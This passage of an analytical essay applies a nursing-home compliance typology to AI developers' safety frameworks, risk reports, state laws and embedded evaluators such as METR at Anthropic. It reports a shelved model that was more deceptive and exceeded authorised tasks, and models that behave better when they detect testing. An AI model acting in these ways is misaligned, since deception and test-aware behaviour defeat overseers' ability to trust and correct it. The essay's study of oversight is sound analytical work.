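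A numerical staffing minimum also helps address weaknesses in American regulation. Regulators can use payroll records to check it for any day, not just the day of an inspection, and managers cannot meet it by writing better care plans. But like Australia's care minutes, it would not ensure that nurses use their time well, and managers who only want to comply would hire no more staff than it requires.

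California's experience is less encouraging. Cheng and League estimate that the state's 100-bed rule added little registered-nurse staffing even in the homes it covered, and discouraged other homes from growing. The federal rule would have been harder to avoid because it applied to homes of every size and set minimum staffing hours per resident. It might still have led some homes to admit fewer people.

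In 2026, Senate Democrats introduced the Nurses Belong in Nursing Homes Act, which would require a nurse in every home at all times. In October, President Trump announced a $275 million programme to recruit and retain nursing-home nurses, as Baehr (2026) reported in *Trump announces $275M nursing-home nurse initiative at Florida midterm rally*. That is about a twentieth of the average annual savings CMS estimates from the repeal.

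For now, inspectors must decide for themselves whether a home has enough nurses for its residents' needs. Iowa inspectors cited homes for insufficient staffing 87 times in the 2026 fiscal year, more than in any other state, according to News From The States' *Iowa nursing homes lead the nation in short-staffing violations* (2026). Iowa may have unusually short-staffed homes or unusually strict inspectors, and the number of citations doesn't show which.

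## Applying the typology to AI developers' compliance documents (2023–2026)

AI developers also write much of the evidence that outsiders use to judge them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies with the most advanced models publish documents that describe their models' dangers, the tests their staff have run and the safeguards they use. Since 2025, laws in the European Union and California have made some of these documents compulsory. Their readers are in much the same position as a nursing-home inspector with a turning chart, because a company can complete the document whether or not anyone uses it to make decisions.

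*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing under EU law, cites *The Audit Society*, Michael Power's book on rituals of verification. But nobody appears to have classified AI developers using the nursing-home researchers' typology, and nobody has tested whether two people reading the same documents would classify a developer in the same way.

### What developers have to write

A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Twenty companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A system card, which Google calls a model card, describes the tests a developer ran on one model. In February and August 2026, Anthropic published risk reports in which it assessed the danger from its models as a group.

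Lawmakers have mostly turned these practices into legal duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, identifies four duties common to all of them: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. The strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that resembled industry practice became law.

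| Rule | What a large developer must write | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each covered model, both for the EU's AI Office | The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Signing the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework and a transparency report on each new model | In force since January 2026 |
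| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Californian transparency report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment, and the role of any outside evaluator, according to the technology site TensorFeed. These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside evaluation. CSIS notes that Californian legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and that New York dropped its version after fierce opposition. Illinois legislators have since approved a bill, S.B. 315, that requires outside evaluation.

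These laws mostly regulate how developers describe their practices. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gives SB 53 two points out of five for governance because it only requires large developers to describe how they govern themselves. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, so the framework is somewhat like a nursing home's care plan. A home could comply with little effort by setting easy goals, and a developer could similarly lower its legal risk by promising less.

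### A sign for each response

The typology describes attitudes, but outsiders can see only what a developer publishes and what it then does. A useful sign of an attitude therefore has to connect a document to a decision. The signs in this table are adapted from the nursing-home definitions, and each could also have another explanation, sometimes an innocent one.

| Response | Sign | What else could produce it |
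|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A bad finding leads the developer to delay, restrict or change a model, at some cost to itself | Pressure from customers, officials or the press |
| Ritualism | The document is complete, but the developer would have made the same decision whatever it found | All the findings were reassuring |
| Game-playing | The developer uses a label, a definition or a date to keep a model outside a rule | The rule is ambiguous, or the label is accurate |
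| Resistance | The developer openly refuses to comply and gives reasons | The rule really is a bad one |
| Disengagement | No document appears and nobody explains why | The rule does not apply to the company |

Ritualism is the hardest of these to establish, because identifying it requires knowing what a developer would have done if the tests had gone badly. When models pass every test, committed and ritualistic developers alike will release them on schedule. It is easier to tell them apart if the company stated in advance which result would stop a release. Comparing successive documents also helps, because it can show whether the conclusions change with the evidence.

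Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses a similar standard in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

Resistance is easier to recognise. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The Act's duties still apply to Meta, so the refusal concerned how to comply. In nursing homes, resisters like this often complied later if the regulator listened to them, so an open refusal to sign is not necessarily the most worrying response in the table.

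### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google and other companies had promised to publish safety information about significant new models. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. Sixty British parliamentarians rejected this explanation and accused Google of breaking its commitments, as Time reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025).

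They are in effect accusing Google of game-playing. If a company can call a model experimental while the public is already using it, the promise to publish has little force. In Google's defence, developers do use early releases to find faults before they finish a product, and Google did publish the card. The delay is also weak evidence about the tests themselves, since Google may have used them to decide on the release and then been slow to write them up. Under SB 53 a developer must publish its report by the time it deploys a model, so a company that wanted to delay would now have to argue about what counts as deployment.

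OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks much more like commitment. The company had planned to launch the model in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. This finding appears to have changed the company's decision and led it to give up a product.

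On a less generous reading, OpenAI may have held the model back for commercial reasons alone. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised, and customers would not want an assistant like that. OpenAI also wrote the standards and ran the tests. A better test of commitment would be whether it held back a model that customers badly wanted but that failed a test for a danger they would not notice. Even so, a company that ran its safety tests only for show would have been more likely to release the model and describe the problem in its system card.

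### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's case has the fullest public record. Its safety framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because models that help build their successors could leave people too little time to check each one. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it could observe or expect progress at twice its normal rate, provided AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration seems likely.

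METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already criticised the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but did not think the report established this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of the model's users. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

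This is close to the sign of ritualism, because Anthropic's conclusion seems not to have depended much on the evidence it presented. But Anthropic's staff used the model every day, so they may have known that it could not do research on its own and written up a correct conclusion carelessly. Gaps in nursing-home charts were ambiguous in the same way.

The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than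 "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

METR published its own measurements on the same day, 5 November. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

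Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings for investors changed within two weeks:

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in the past, and might imminently meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

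In the last of these, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

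Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic had also chosen to give METR the private report, without which nobody outside the company could have compared the two versions.

A harsher reading is that the August wording was game-playing. A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic could defend the public statement as literally true, but it would have given readers a more reassuring impression than the private version. The company announced the change in a document for investors. Companies can face legal liability for misleading shareholders, and that risk may have prompted the admission as much as the safety framework did. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

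The sign for commitment depends mainly on what Anthropic did after deciding that it had met the threshold. The framework commits the company to plans such as recording critical AI-development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Another plan was to become better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had marked a version of it as completed in October, so that goal can't count as a response to the November decision.

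The best evidence of a response came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei announced the pause in his essay (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, after reading the first investor filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The pause counts against his prediction that it would not slow down. But it applies to public release, whereas the acceleration METR measured comes from Anthropic's use of models inside the company.

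Other parts of the August report give mixed evidence of ritualism. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against biological-weapons requests had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. A company writing only for show would have had little reason to include either. But Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic repeatedly concedes objections without changing its conclusions, which is the sign of ritualism. The trust that helps govern the company also had not asked for an external review of the report, though it could have.

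These signs do not add up to a single posture for the company, and Merton's categories do not require one.

### New York's missing bias audits

An older New York City law, which applies to employers rather than AI developers, shows how little an absence of documents can reveal. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers who use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit and post a summary online. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits.

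The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so what looks like mass disengagement may have several explanations. Some of the 373 others may have used no such tool. Some may have kept a manager nominally in charge so that the law would not apply, which would be game-playing. Others may have ignored the law altogether. Wright and colleagues could not work out a compliance rate because these cases look the same from outside.

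In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the state comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed. City officials had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The gap recalls the American studies in which two teams visited the same nursing homes.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly read what developers gave them. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. In a comparable nursing-home inspection, inspectors would see only the home's records, and its manager could suppress their report.

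Anthropic has since let six METR employees into its offices. They have company laptops and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR employees to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently in large banks. In November, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes its agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

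| | American nursing-home inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | Set by law | By agreement, and Anthropic can decline individual requests | By agreement, within a set scope |
| Control over publication | The regulator's own supervisors | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in agreed categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
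| Power over what they find | Can recommend sanctions | None beyond publication | None beyond publication |

One clear advantage of these arrangements over inspections is that a developer would find it hard to keep up a performance for people who work in the building every day. American nursing homes, by contrast, bring in extra nurses for the weeks around an inspection. Assessors who stay can also learn informally how the organisation works, as the monitors did in the HIV clinics that Heimer and Gazley studied. But they may grow too friendly with the staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its acceleration assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, although it used free access to Anthropic's models for the work.

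It is less certain that the assessors observe the equivalent of care. For that assessment, about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and about 15 interviews. Brinsa notes that they neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. They were like inspectors who read the charts and talk to the nurses but do not follow the medication round. This was probably reasonable for a study of how fast research was going. Assessing whether a model is safe would require more, such as testing it directly and reading logs of the real work it does for staff.

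The interviews showed why talking to staff is not enough. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving about two times faster. The employees were not necessarily exaggerating, because an engineer can write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run.

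Observing models is difficult because they can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is a little like a nursing home that is fully staffed on inspection day, although the developer, unlike the home's managers, may not know it is happening.

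Readers also see less of an AI assessment than they would of a nursing-home inspection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and it is a safety reason if faster progress is dangerous, but the redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial position. METR remarked that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Australian inspectors in the 1980s had to justify every rating in writing, whereas METR could publish its rating but had to leave out much of the justification.

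EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are important as well as access. The nursing-home researchers would have recognised the call for repeatable tests as a request for inter-rater reliability. Nobody has yet published a study in which two teams independently assess the same developer. OpenAI could make this possible by letting two of its four assessors examine the same question without conferring.

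### Where the typology fits AI badly

Motives are even harder to infer from AI documents than in nursing homes. Braithwaite and colleagues could watch managers at work and survey them about their attitudes, but no comparable research exists on the staff who write system cards. An AI developer, like a nursing home, also employs many people with different aims. The researcher who runs a test may be committed to its purpose while the executive who sets the release date has never read the result, and readers cannot tell from the published document which of them had more influence.

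A deeper difficulty is that AI safety has no agreed outcome measure equivalent to a nursing home's rate of pressure sores. Nursing-home researchers could check a home's records against what had happened to its residents. The American laws define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS. A developer may go years without causing such harm, through good safety work or luck. Smaller incidents are easier to count, but a company that looks harder for them will find more, so a rising count can be a good sign.

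METR measured speed, not safety, and even that measurement is uncertain. Its main benchmark analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable analytic choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff also disagreed about the overall conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If well-informed evaluators cannot agree on whether a developer has crossed a threshold, outsiders should be slow to classify the developer as a game-player for saying that it hasn't.

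Developers also write many of the standards by which others judge them. The nursing-home industry helped to negotiate Australia's 31 standards, but a government adopted them and sent its own inspectors. SB 53 requires a developer to follow a framework that the developer wrote and can revise. Anthropic's August report lists changes since its previous report to the company's thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, and to its rules on redaction and review. Readers have to compare the old and new text to find out whether changes like these correct mistakes or move a threshold that a model is about to reach.

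Developers also commonly assess their own work. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* observes that they essentially report to their own governance bodies. At Google DeepMind, for example, an internal safety council reviews how the company carries out its framework. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company set a goal of outperforming its paid outside testers, assessed its performance in its own report, and declared the goal complete three months early. This goal was more demanding than a care-plan goal of swearing less than once a week, since Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could succeed. The company also compared its results with what outsiders had found over almost five months.

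Developers also try to shape the law. Anthropic published a proposed framework for legislators while the main state bills were under discussion. One of its draft bills leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In Merton's scheme, the ritualist accepts means that somebody else prescribed. But a developer that helped write the rules may follow them sincerely because it believes in them, or because it made sure they would be easy to follow.

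The documents still have some use. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* argues that safety frameworks make a developer's judgement reviewable by assigning evidence and decisions to particular people. In the dispute over 1.97, for example, METR could challenge Anthropic's wording only because Anthropic had written the figures down.

The comparison with nursing homes is weakest on what a bad result means to the company. No home wants its residents to have pressure sores, and a home that reports more of them is admitting a failure. But Anthropic's threshold measures a danger that is also something the company is trying to achieve. In Mowshowitz's reading, the first investor filing puts AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A home has an obvious motive to report too few falls, while a developer selling shares might have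 reasons both to understate how fast its research is accelerating, to avoid alarming the public, and to overstate it, to attract investors.
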